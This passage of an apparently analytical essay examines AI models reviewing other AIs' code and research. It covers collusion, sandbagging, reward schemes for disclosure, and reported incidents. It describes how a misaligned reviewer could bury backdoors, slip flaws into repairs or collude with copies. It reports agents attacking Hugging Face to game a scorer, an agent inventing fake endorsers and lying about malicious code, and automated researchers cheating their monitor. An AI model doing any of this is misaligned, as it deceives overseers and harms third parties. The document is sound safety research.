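| Invents a flaw | Usually, because the program doesn't fail as described | Usually |
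| Buries a serious flaw under trivial ones | No, because every report is true | Yes, if the second reviewer ranks the reports |
| Proposes a repair that adds a flaw | No, because it shows only that the old flaw is gone | Yes, if the second reviewer treats the repair as new code |
| Stays silent about a flaw | No, because there is nothing to run | Only if the second reviewer finds the flaw and reports it |

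Invented flaws are the easiest to deal with. If the reviewer claims that `may_withdraw` crashes when the balance is zero, a person can run it with a balance of zero. An invented flaw is poor evidence of bad intent, because ordinary models often invent flaws. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the reasons five models gave for rejecting correct code and found that the same four complaints dominated for all of them: logic errors, mistakes at boundary values, misread specifications and failure to meet requirements that nobody had stated. Running the code doesn't settle the last kind of complaint. If the reviewer objects that the function approves withdrawals above 10,000, a test will confirm that it does, and the person can reject the objection only by knowing that the bank never set such a limit.

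Burying a flaw works because people have limited time to check reports. Suppose a person has two hours and needs 15 minutes per report, so they can check eight. If the reviewer files 40 correct reports in random order and one of them describes a backdoor, the person has a 20% chance of reaching it. If the reviewer puts that report last and calls the backdoor a matter of style, the person won't reach it. The reviewer's recall and precision could both be 100%, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

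A misaligned reviewer can use the trust it earns from a correct bug report to get a harmful repair accepted. It could report the exact-balance bug in `may_withdraw` and propose a repair that fixes the bug but also skips the balance check for one payment reference. The person reruns the witness, with a balance of 100 and a withdrawal of 100, and sees that the bug is fixed. Code written by a reviewer needs the same scrutiny as any other code. Developers can reduce the risk by having a different model write the repair.

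A reviewer that keeps quiet about a flaw loses the reward for reporting it but leaves almost no evidence. Even if someone else finds the flaw later, the developers have to work out whether the reviewer missed it or chose not to report it. Suppose a reviewer that catches 80% of planted flaws misses five real ones in a row. If the real flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones, the chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 3,000. The real flaws may have been harder to find, so the streak would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove intent.

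A second review is the main defence against a reviewer that doesn't report a flaw it has found. It fails if neither reviewer can detect the flaw, or if both detect it but withhold it. Tests with planted flaws can reveal a shared blind spot but may not reveal collusion, because colluding reviewers could report every flaw they recognise as a test.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

Models from the same family have similar designs, training texts and rewards. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that they therefore tend to miss the same things, so using one to review another's code adds little. The problem is worse without a specification, because the reviewer then has nothing to compare the code with except the code itself.

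Measuring this is harder than counting how often two models agree, since two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the two are both right or both wrong, and let *b* be the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A standard measure of how similar their mistakes are is

*κ* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 if the models always fail together.

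Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of backdoors. If their misses are unrelated, both catch 64% and both miss 4%, so *b* is 68%. If they instead agree on 84% of the backdoors, *κ* is 0.5. They disagree on the other 16%, so each misses 8% that the other catches. Each misses 20% in total, so both miss the same 12%. The second reviewer still helps, but the pair misses three times as many backdoors as it would if their misses were unrelated.

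*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking into account how confident each model was. Models acting as judges are known to favour their own output, and the paper used the refined measure to test whether choosing a different model as the judge is enough to solve this problem.

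In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The study also measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to each model's on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of this could reflect accuracy, because better models get higher marks and also resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

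Goel and colleagues also found that the problem may grow as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a similar result from Kim and colleagues, who analysed more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

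None of these tests involved searching code for flaws, and Goel and colleagues found only a correlation between a model's similarity to its judge and the judge's leniency. To show that similarity causes the leniency, they would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

Some of the earlier evidence on self-preference was also weaker than it looked. A judge that can't answer a question may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell them apart, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this with a comparison in which the judge had no answer of its own to favour. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, but they accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference.

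### Whether a different model helps

To test the effect of a second review, Song had several models review 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

This is a useful gain, but it may not come from the difference between the models. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the writer's own model. Only a third of the work was code, and the rest was tutorials and presentation scripts.

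*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found less benefit from mixing models. It had five models review 150 samples of code and combined one model's findings with another's. The second model added false alarms but few new bugs, and on 19 samples none of the five found anything. The models may have missed those bugs because they were trained similarly, or because the bugs were hard for any reviewer to see in the extract it was given. A team looking for a backdoor might still accept the extra false alarms for a small rise in recall.

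Chance can also make one model look different from another. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), two model families reviewed the same change, and each found problems the other had missed. A second run of the same model might also have found new problems, since two runs of a single review method had scored 15 and 20 out of 24. Developers can test whether adding a different model helps by comparing it with another run of the first.

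Reviewers can't give independent opinions if one knows the other's verdict, however different they are. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent had correctly moved 21 files. One judge was falsely told that an expert had found that the agent failed. The judge still confirmed that all 21 files had moved, as it had without the false message, but it then used a reading it called "debatable" to mark the task as unmet. A second reviewer should therefore see the code and specification before it sees the first reviewer's report.

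### Reviewers that want the same thing

Unlike reviewers with a shared blind spot, colluding reviewers choose not to report a flaw they have noticed. Copies of one model might collude because they have the same weights, so if training gave one of them an unintended aim, the others have it too. They may not even need to communicate, because each can work out what it would do in the other's place.

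In the second part of his interview with Patel, Shulman described the worst case for the many safety schemes that rely on one AI to police others. If all the AIs would like to take control from people and see a chance to act at the same time, none has a reason to stop the others.

The reward in the loop assumes that the reviewer doesn't care what happens to the writer. Let the reviewer earn *r* for a confirmed flaw and let the writer lose *w*. If each model cares only about its own reward, the reviewer gains *r* by reporting. If they care about their total, a report changes it by

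*r* − *w*.

The writer and reviewer together get more reward by staying silent about flaws when *w* is larger than *r*, and by having the writer plant flaws for the reviewer to find when *r* is larger than *w*. Setting *r* and *w* equal removes both incentives, but also the pair's incentive to report anything. And if the models are trying to keep a backdoor open rather than get reward, no choice of *r* and *w* will get them to report it.

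The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion is much less likely among many differing AI systems with separate tasks. To collude, the systems would need compatible aims and a way to coordinate, and each additional system could reveal the plan. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of staying silent about a backdoor, all five would stay silent about 3% of the time. Five copies of one reviewer that always make the same choice would all stay silent 50% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

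Shulman would also prefer many smaller models working separately on small parts of a problem, because it is harder for any one of them to prepare a serious attack alongside its assigned work. He accepted that this slows the work down. It also makes code review less thorough, because a reviewer that sees only one file would miss flaws that appear only when two files interact, such as the mix-up between euros and cents. The bank could instead give several different reviewers the whole project and keep them from communicating, though this would cost more.

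### Paying a model to reveal a plot

Shulman's main answer to collusion is to make disclosure pay. He thought that a model with an elaborate plot would probably know about it, at least some of the time. Developers could then use that knowledge against the plot:

1. They ask the model for circumstances in which a copy of it would break the rules, for example by putting a backdoor into a program.
2. The model proposes an experiment that would show this.
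3. The developers run the experiment on a copy and look at the result.
4. If the copy breaks the rules, they reward the model that proposed the experiment.

People can see whether a model's copy planted a backdoor without following the model's reasoning. Unlike human conspirators, models that collude would each have to keep the secret while training pushes them towards whatever report earns the highest rating. A report with evidence of the collusion would earn the highest rating.

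Patel objected that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, did good work for their employers and still passed on secrets. Shulman replied that nobody was adjusting the spies' brains. A spy can take a salary without becoming loyal, but training changes the model itself so that it does more of whatever was rewarded, whether or not it cared about the reward.

This is a strong argument if the model sometimes discloses. Training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. If a model discloses with probability *p* each time it is asked, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

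1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a disclosure, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, which training can then reinforce. If the chance is one in a billion, the same number of attempts has only about a 0.01% chance of producing any. Shulman's case therefore depends on conspiring models occasionally disclosing the secret. That seems likely for models whose behaviour varies from run to run, but less likely for a very capable model that is determined to keep the secret.

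### How the reward could fail

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately performs worse than it can. A sandbagging reviewer would avoid finding backdoors or proposing experiments that work. Shulman thought it possible but relatively unlikely that models could keep this up while earning rewards for doing well, and he wanted researchers to test for it.

The reviewer could also perform well in training and deliberately fail to report a backdoor only when it believes the backdoor is real. Shulman conceded that a perfect model, which always knew when it would get caught, might be honest only when observed. An actual model will sometimes mistake a real backdoor for a test. If it does so 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it has only a 5% chance of reporting a single real backdoor, but a 92% chance of reporting at least one of 50. One such report would give the developers reason to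 investigate every copy.

Patel also objected that punishing a person whenever a lie detector goes off might just produce a better liar. Training a model against a detector could do the same, because the model may still tell lies that the detector misses. Shulman answered that researchers can test this in advance by deliberately training a model to say something false, such as that the sky is green, while a detector monitors it, and checking whether the model eventually evades detection. If it does, they know not to rely on that detector, although they still have to build a better one. Rewarding a reviewer for confirmed disclosures carries less of this risk than punishing detected lies, because the reward depends on a result that people can see.

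Rewarding accusations also encourages false ones. Suppose a reviewer gets a reward of 1 for a confirmed bug, 10 for a confirmed backdoor, and 0 for a rejected claim. An input that triggers a bug can't prove that the bug was planted deliberately, so calling an ordinary bug a backdoor has a higher expected reward whenever people have more than a 10% chance of believing it. A misaligned reviewer might also accuse an honest reviewer to get it removed.

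Shulman's experiments avoid this problem by rewarding only behaviour that people can reproduce, but they could also encourage misbehaviour. If a model earns rewards by showing that its copies plant backdoors under some odd condition, training may favour models that do plant them under that condition. The developers would then confirm more and more misbehaviour, some of it created by their own reward. They could check for this by testing copies saved before the training.

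### What agents did together in July 2026

These arguments were mostly theoretical until July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reconstructs the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and within a few days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

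Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, but the agents still tried to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave this kind of reason, according to an AI analysis that METR didn't have time to check carefully.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

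For the loop, the most worrying detail is that several agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own exercise in order to get results that would help the other agents. This behaviour makes *r* − *w* matter more than *r*. But many of these agents believed they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and testing, and a researcher suggested to METR that this could explain why the agents cooperated so readily.

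Drexler's argument relies partly on isolating agents, and the attack shows that isolation can fail. The attack is weaker evidence about his main point, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and had the same goal. It doesn't test Shulman's proposal, because nobody offered the agents a reward for disclosure.

### A maintainer who said no

Later that month, an agent tried to get harmful code past a human reviewer. In *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

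In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When a user identified the code as malicious, the agent said it had included the code by accident. The Record, a computer security news site, reports that the agent then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look like independent feedback. The maintainer rejected the code.

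The agent had understood why people trust a second opinion and tried to fake one. Several approvals of the same code are worth little unless the bank knows they come from separate reviewers. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but AISI warned that in several cases the outcome had depended narrowly on human vigilance. A company that merges code after AI review alone has no maintainer who could refuse it.

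AISI hadn't told any agent to deceive people. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. In other runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI couldn't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

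Neither incident shows that a model had a lasting aim of its own, such as taking control from people. In both, the agents were trying to complete their assigned exercise, and METR found that agents that tampered with their records did so to fool the scorer, not people. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated.

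But a reviewer could mislead people without a grand plan, by staying silent about a problem because it expects a clean report to score well. The incidents make this kind of misalignment quite believable. They are much weaker evidence that reviewers would give up every reward for years to protect a hidden backdoor.

### METR's own reviewer

When METR investigated the attack, it had to trust a possibly misaligned reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had the model read them and pick out what mattered.

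The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When METR asked another AI analyst to look again, its review was even less accurate, suggesting that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too worrying because other agents had approved the change.

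METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying. A shared blind spot, a habit of siding with similar models, or deliberate protection of a copy could each have produced the same two accounts. The investigators caught the omission because they understood the underlying events well. The AI analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, which they couldn't check this way, and they said they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere.

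## Extending the method from code to research

The thousand pages of AI analysis that METR couldn't check were research, so nobody could test them by running them. Many people in AI safety still want to use models for research, especially research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment). Reviewers would then have to find flaws in experiments, arguments and safety plans.

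### What code offers that research doesn't

People can run a program and see many of its failures within seconds. They can also plant a flaw in a correct program and know exactly what a good report has to mention. How much of this carries over depends on the kind of work:

| Work under review | What a person can run | How to plant a flaw | When a missed flaw shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function `may_withdraw` | The function, in seconds | Change `<=` to `<` | When a customer withdraws the whole balance |
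| A mathematical proof | A proof checker, if the proof is in a formal language | Break one step | Possibly never |
| An experiment on a small model | The experiment, in hours or days | Let test questions leak into the training data | When somebody repeats it properly |
| A plan for keeping a future model safe | Very little until the model exists | Start from a plan known to be sound, if there is one | Possibly after the model has done harm |

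The safety plan also has the vaguest specification. People who agree that a future model should "stay under human control" may disagree about whether a plan achieves this, even when they have all the facts.

Leike argues that research is nevertheless easier to judge than to do. His main evidence in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The formula for *κ* in the previous section then gives about 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Committees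 can also agree on a paper whose flaw neither of them noticed.

Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Most buyers can't test them because that takes expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of products that lack the benefits or ingredients they advertise. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about household goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A safety plan could easily be closer to a supplement than to a conference paper in how hard it is to check.

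### Recursive reward modelling

If people can't judge a piece of research alone, they may manage with help from models that learned on easier tasks. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike helped develop, builds up this help in stages. For research on how to stop a model from lying, it could go like this:

1. People judge something they can handle alone, such as whether a reported error in a table of results is real.
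2. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use it to train an assistant that finds such errors.
3. With the assistant's help, people judge something harder, such as whether a whole experiment supports its conclusion. Their judgements train the next assistant.
4. With both assistants, people judge a research plan that rests on many experiments, and the process repeats.

The model that writes the plan works on the whole task, and only the evaluation is divided into smaller pieces. In the simplest version, a second model names the plan's greatest weakness, and a person decides whether that weakness is real and how much it matters. If the person can only pass or reject the plan, the first model is rewarded for a pass and the second for a rejection. This is the loop from the first section with a plan in place of the code. As with code, the person has to be able to dismiss invented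 weaknesses, because the second model gains from any rejection.

Errors pass from one level to the next when people rely on an assistant to make judgements. Suppose the first assistant never notices when test questions have leaked into the training data. Experiments with a leak produce better results, so people who rely on this assistant rate them highly. Training on these ratings then rewards models for running leaky experiments, and the next assistant learns to treat such experiments as good work.

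A simple model shows how quickly this could add up. Let *h* be the share of flaws that people catch alone at some level, and let *k* be the share of an assistant's skill that survives the move to harder work. Assume that each assistant learns to catch only the share of flaws that people could confirm one level down, since nobody rewarded it for the others. Then

share caught = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *k* × (share caught one level down).

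With invented values for *h*, this gives:

| Level | People alone | With assistants, *k* = 0.9 | With assistants, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | no assistant yet | no assistant yet |
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 74% |
| 3 | 20% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 5% | 75% | 37% |

Assistants help a lot at level 4, even in the worse case. But once people alone catch almost nothing, each further level multiplies the share by roughly *k*, much as each extra reviewer in the Backdoor Code chains added another chance to fail. In the model, assistants and people also miss flaws independently of each other. If in practice they tend to miss the same ones, the shares fall faster.

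As a safeguard, Leike wants people to evaluate each assistant's task separately before they rely on its help. He doesn't expect the method to work at every level of difficulty, and says it only has to reach far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

The method may fail early on some tasks. Leike discusses a model that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions. If it designs a drug, people with equally capable assistants still can't tell whether the drug is safe without human trials, and those would miss side effects that take many years to appear. For code, Leike proposes rejecting anything that comes without evidence. If a program relies on the model's "intuition" that some number is prime, the assistant can point out that nothing supports this, and people reject the program whether or not the intuition was right. Like the reply to the halting example,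 this rule also excludes some sound work.

### Would a wrong proposal be easier to write than a right one?

Leike had proposed in March 2022 (the date given in the forum post *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*) that AI should do much of the alignment research. He called the goal a minimal viable product, meaning a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. It could be narrow and work without internet access. It wouldn't have to mention every flaw it knew about, provided people had another way to find them. People would discard any research they couldn't rigorously evaluate. The forum post raises the concern that the same tool could speed up AI research in general even more than alignment research.

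In the forum discussion *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike added that accepting no bad proposal matters much more than recognising every good one. Developers can make up for lost good proposals by generating more. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is sound:

- A strict judge accepts 10% of sound proposals and one in 100,000 unsound ones. The judge reads about 9,100 proposals for each one accepted, and 91% of the accepted proposals are sound.
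- A lenient judge accepts 90% of sound proposals and 1% of unsound ones. The judge accepts about one proposal in 92, but only 8% of the accepted proposals are sound.

The strict judge is clearly better if proposals take little effort to produce. But a proposal is accepted when the reviewer reports no flaws, so to reject nearly every unsound proposal, the reviewer has to find a flaw in nearly every one. Leike's condition therefore requires almost perfect recall, which is where reviewers are weakest. He thought people were unlikely to meet it unaided. His hope rests on a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

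Critics in the discussion doubted even this. One commenter objected that training a model to write proposals that look promising also trains it to write proposals that fool the reader. Another illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In this example, 2^200 of all texts of 10,000 bits (about 200 words) are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those would work. A system that picks a promising-looking proposal at random then has a one in 2^100 chance of picking one that works. Even if five years of study by an excellent researcher reduced the number of promising-looking proposals to 2^150, the chance would be one in 2^50, or about one in a million billion.

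A commenter who disagreed replied that the same count applies to people, and would imply that nearly everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive and wrong. This commenter called that "kind of true and kind of not true". Almost all the programs that pass the two unit tests for `may_withdraw` do something absurd on other inputs, yet programmers and models usually write sensible ones because they don't choose at random. The count alone is therefore weak evidence about what a model will write, which depends on how training changes its choices. The commenter who gave the numbers partly agreed, and concluded that the system needs a strong pull towards truth from somewhere other than human approval.

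Supporters of the count answered that people can inspect their own thinking and trust the process that produced a proposal. A model's thinking may be so different from a person's that a readable chain of reasoning is easier for it to fake than to follow. The opposing commenter thought that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but that good work soon becomes easier when they are long and well-informed critics point out holes. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a model made people accept more of its wrong answers, supports the claim about short evaluations, since the judges had at most ten minutes per answer, but it didn't test the claim about long ones.

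Leike also argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal, human alignment research is in trouble too, because whoever finds a solution won't be able to convince anyone else. A commenter expected that convincing people would instead be too easy, since they readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. People may also judge honest human proposals more reliably than proposals a superhuman model has tuned for the highest score. Leike conceded that this was a fair point. It weakens his argument considerably, because a human author may be mistaken but usually isn't trying to hide a flaw from the reader.

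Both sides used cryptography as an example. One commenter had no doubt that recognising a good encryption method is easier than inventing one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good method looks like. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Judging a design may be quick, but only after decades of discovering attacks, and alignment research doesn't have decades of such work behind it. A commenter who favoured delegating alignment research to models argued that people who have done a lot of it themselves are more likely to know what to look for in a model's work, so delegation doesn't make their own research pointless.

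### A blue banana on the screen

Shulman avoids the dispute by judging the outcome of an experiment instead of the argument for a plan. In his interview with Patel, he imagined a computer with no network connection. Developers let a model type commands on it and train the model to break through the computer's protections and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, people know the protections have failed, even if they don't understand how the model did it.

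The banana demonstrates a flaw in a safeguard, and the same method works for other safeguards. For example, if developers train a model to slip something past human readers, they can check afterwards whether it succeeded. They learn less from a screen that produces no banana. The protections may hold, a more capable model might have beaten them, or the model may have deliberately failed. To interpret the result, the developers need evidence about how hard the model tried.

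Shulman also acknowledged that developers can't safely run the most important experiment, in which a very capable model attacks the real servers, because they may not be able to recover if it succeeds. They have to experiment with weaker models, where mistakes do less damage, then extend the results to stronger ones.

He also thought much of the useful work would be easy enough for people to follow. In 2023 he estimated that a few hundred people were working on preventing AI catastrophes, while tens of thousands were advancing AI capabilities. If models raised the share of effort going to safety from less than 1% to 50%, he thought they could make great progress just by doing obvious experiments that nobody had found time for.

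### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Extending results like this to research relies on generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. A model could learn most of its skills from tasks that software can check, such as programs with tests, and then have a final round of training on human judgements of harder work. Supporters of this approach would watch how the model changes its views in response to new evidence. If it does so as sensibly as the most reasonable people, and isn't faking good behaviour, they expect it to work unsupervised for long periods and reach conclusions about as good as people would with more time. Critics answer that this assumes what it should prove, because a model can update sensibly on questions with known answers and still go wrong on questions where nobody can spot the error.

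Leike is closer to the critics here than his general optimism suggests. He notes that generalisation has worked remarkably well so far, since InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in foreign languages. But he doesn't want developers to depend on it, because without evaluation they can't tell when it stops working. He accepts relying on it where people check a random sample of the same kind of work.

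Suppose a model writes 1,000 research reports. After delivery, people pick 50 at random, study them thoroughly and find that 2 are unsound. They can estimate that about 4% of all the reports are unsound, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. If they had picked the 50 easiest reports to check, they would have learned very little about the rest. Random checks therefore let people estimate the share of unsound reports without assuming that hard work is as sound as easy work. This requires that people could check any of the reports, given enough time and help, and the two sides disagree about the ones people couldn't check. Leike is less hopeful about philosophy than about technical research, since a model could write a highly persuasive manifesto that nobody can easily refute.

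### Automated researchers with a score to raise

By 2026 models were doing alignment research that people could measure. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as lying under pressure or telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel:

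1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results. It then writes a short paper describing a new training method before it knows whether the method works.
2. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the agent tries again.

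On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents' target is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one. Because the shares are multiplied, a method that achieves half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

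For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, however, the improvement didn't carry over, which suggests that generalisation depends heavily on a varied set of checks. But the unseen benchmarks were checkable too, so the study can't show that a method would carry over to problems nobody can score.

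Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

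A monitor caught the agents trying to raise the score by cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier result. In others, it wrote training data that imitated the test format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the copy that checked its code. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. But the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share their blind spots, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

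The checks had gaps even where everything was measurable. Methods had to preserve the small model's general abilities, but the check used so few test questions that it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following performance fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held open-ended conversations with the trained model and judged how badly the trained model behaved, so some of the measurements relied on an AI reviewer.

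One experiment resembled the situation recursive reward modelling is meant for. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the conversation test, compared with 72% for the released model. A weaker model can apparently do useful alignment work on a stronger one when there is a score to guide it. Chen and colleagues list cases this doesn't cover, including failures so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them. A backdoor triggered by one secret input would be such a failure.

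### Research that a proof checker can judge

Mathematics offers a stronger check than any benchmark. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike suggests using a model that only proves theorems as a fairly safe research assistant. People would give it a formal statement, it would return a proof or a counterexample, and a proof checker would verify the proof. He expects it to speed up any alignment research based on formal mathematics.

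One critic in the forum discussion agreed that mathematics is much easier to judge than to produce, but attributed this to its precise definitions. Alignment research doesn't yet have such definitions, so the critic expected it to stay hard to judge. A commenter who favoured delegation replied that good definitions are also much easier to recognise than to invent, at least in mathematics and physics.

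The commenter who brought up cryptography doubted that formal proofs would help much with alignment, because people would still need informal arguments that the formal concepts match what they care about. A theorem about an idealised model can be correct without applying to any real model.

### Research with neither a proof nor a score

Much alignment research is too open-ended for either check. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to it, and they expect progress to slow even where people can still measure it. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one needed only about 30 minutes of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If one test took three days instead of half an hour, testing the same number of ideas would take 144 times as long. Alignment could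 then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

For work that people can't evaluate even with assistants, Leike's fallback is to have people do it themselves. He thinks the extra work is less of a problem for alignment research than for a commercial product, because the research doesn't have to compete in a market. But this helps only if people can do the work, and he wanted automated researchers because people may not be able to fully solve alignment themselves.
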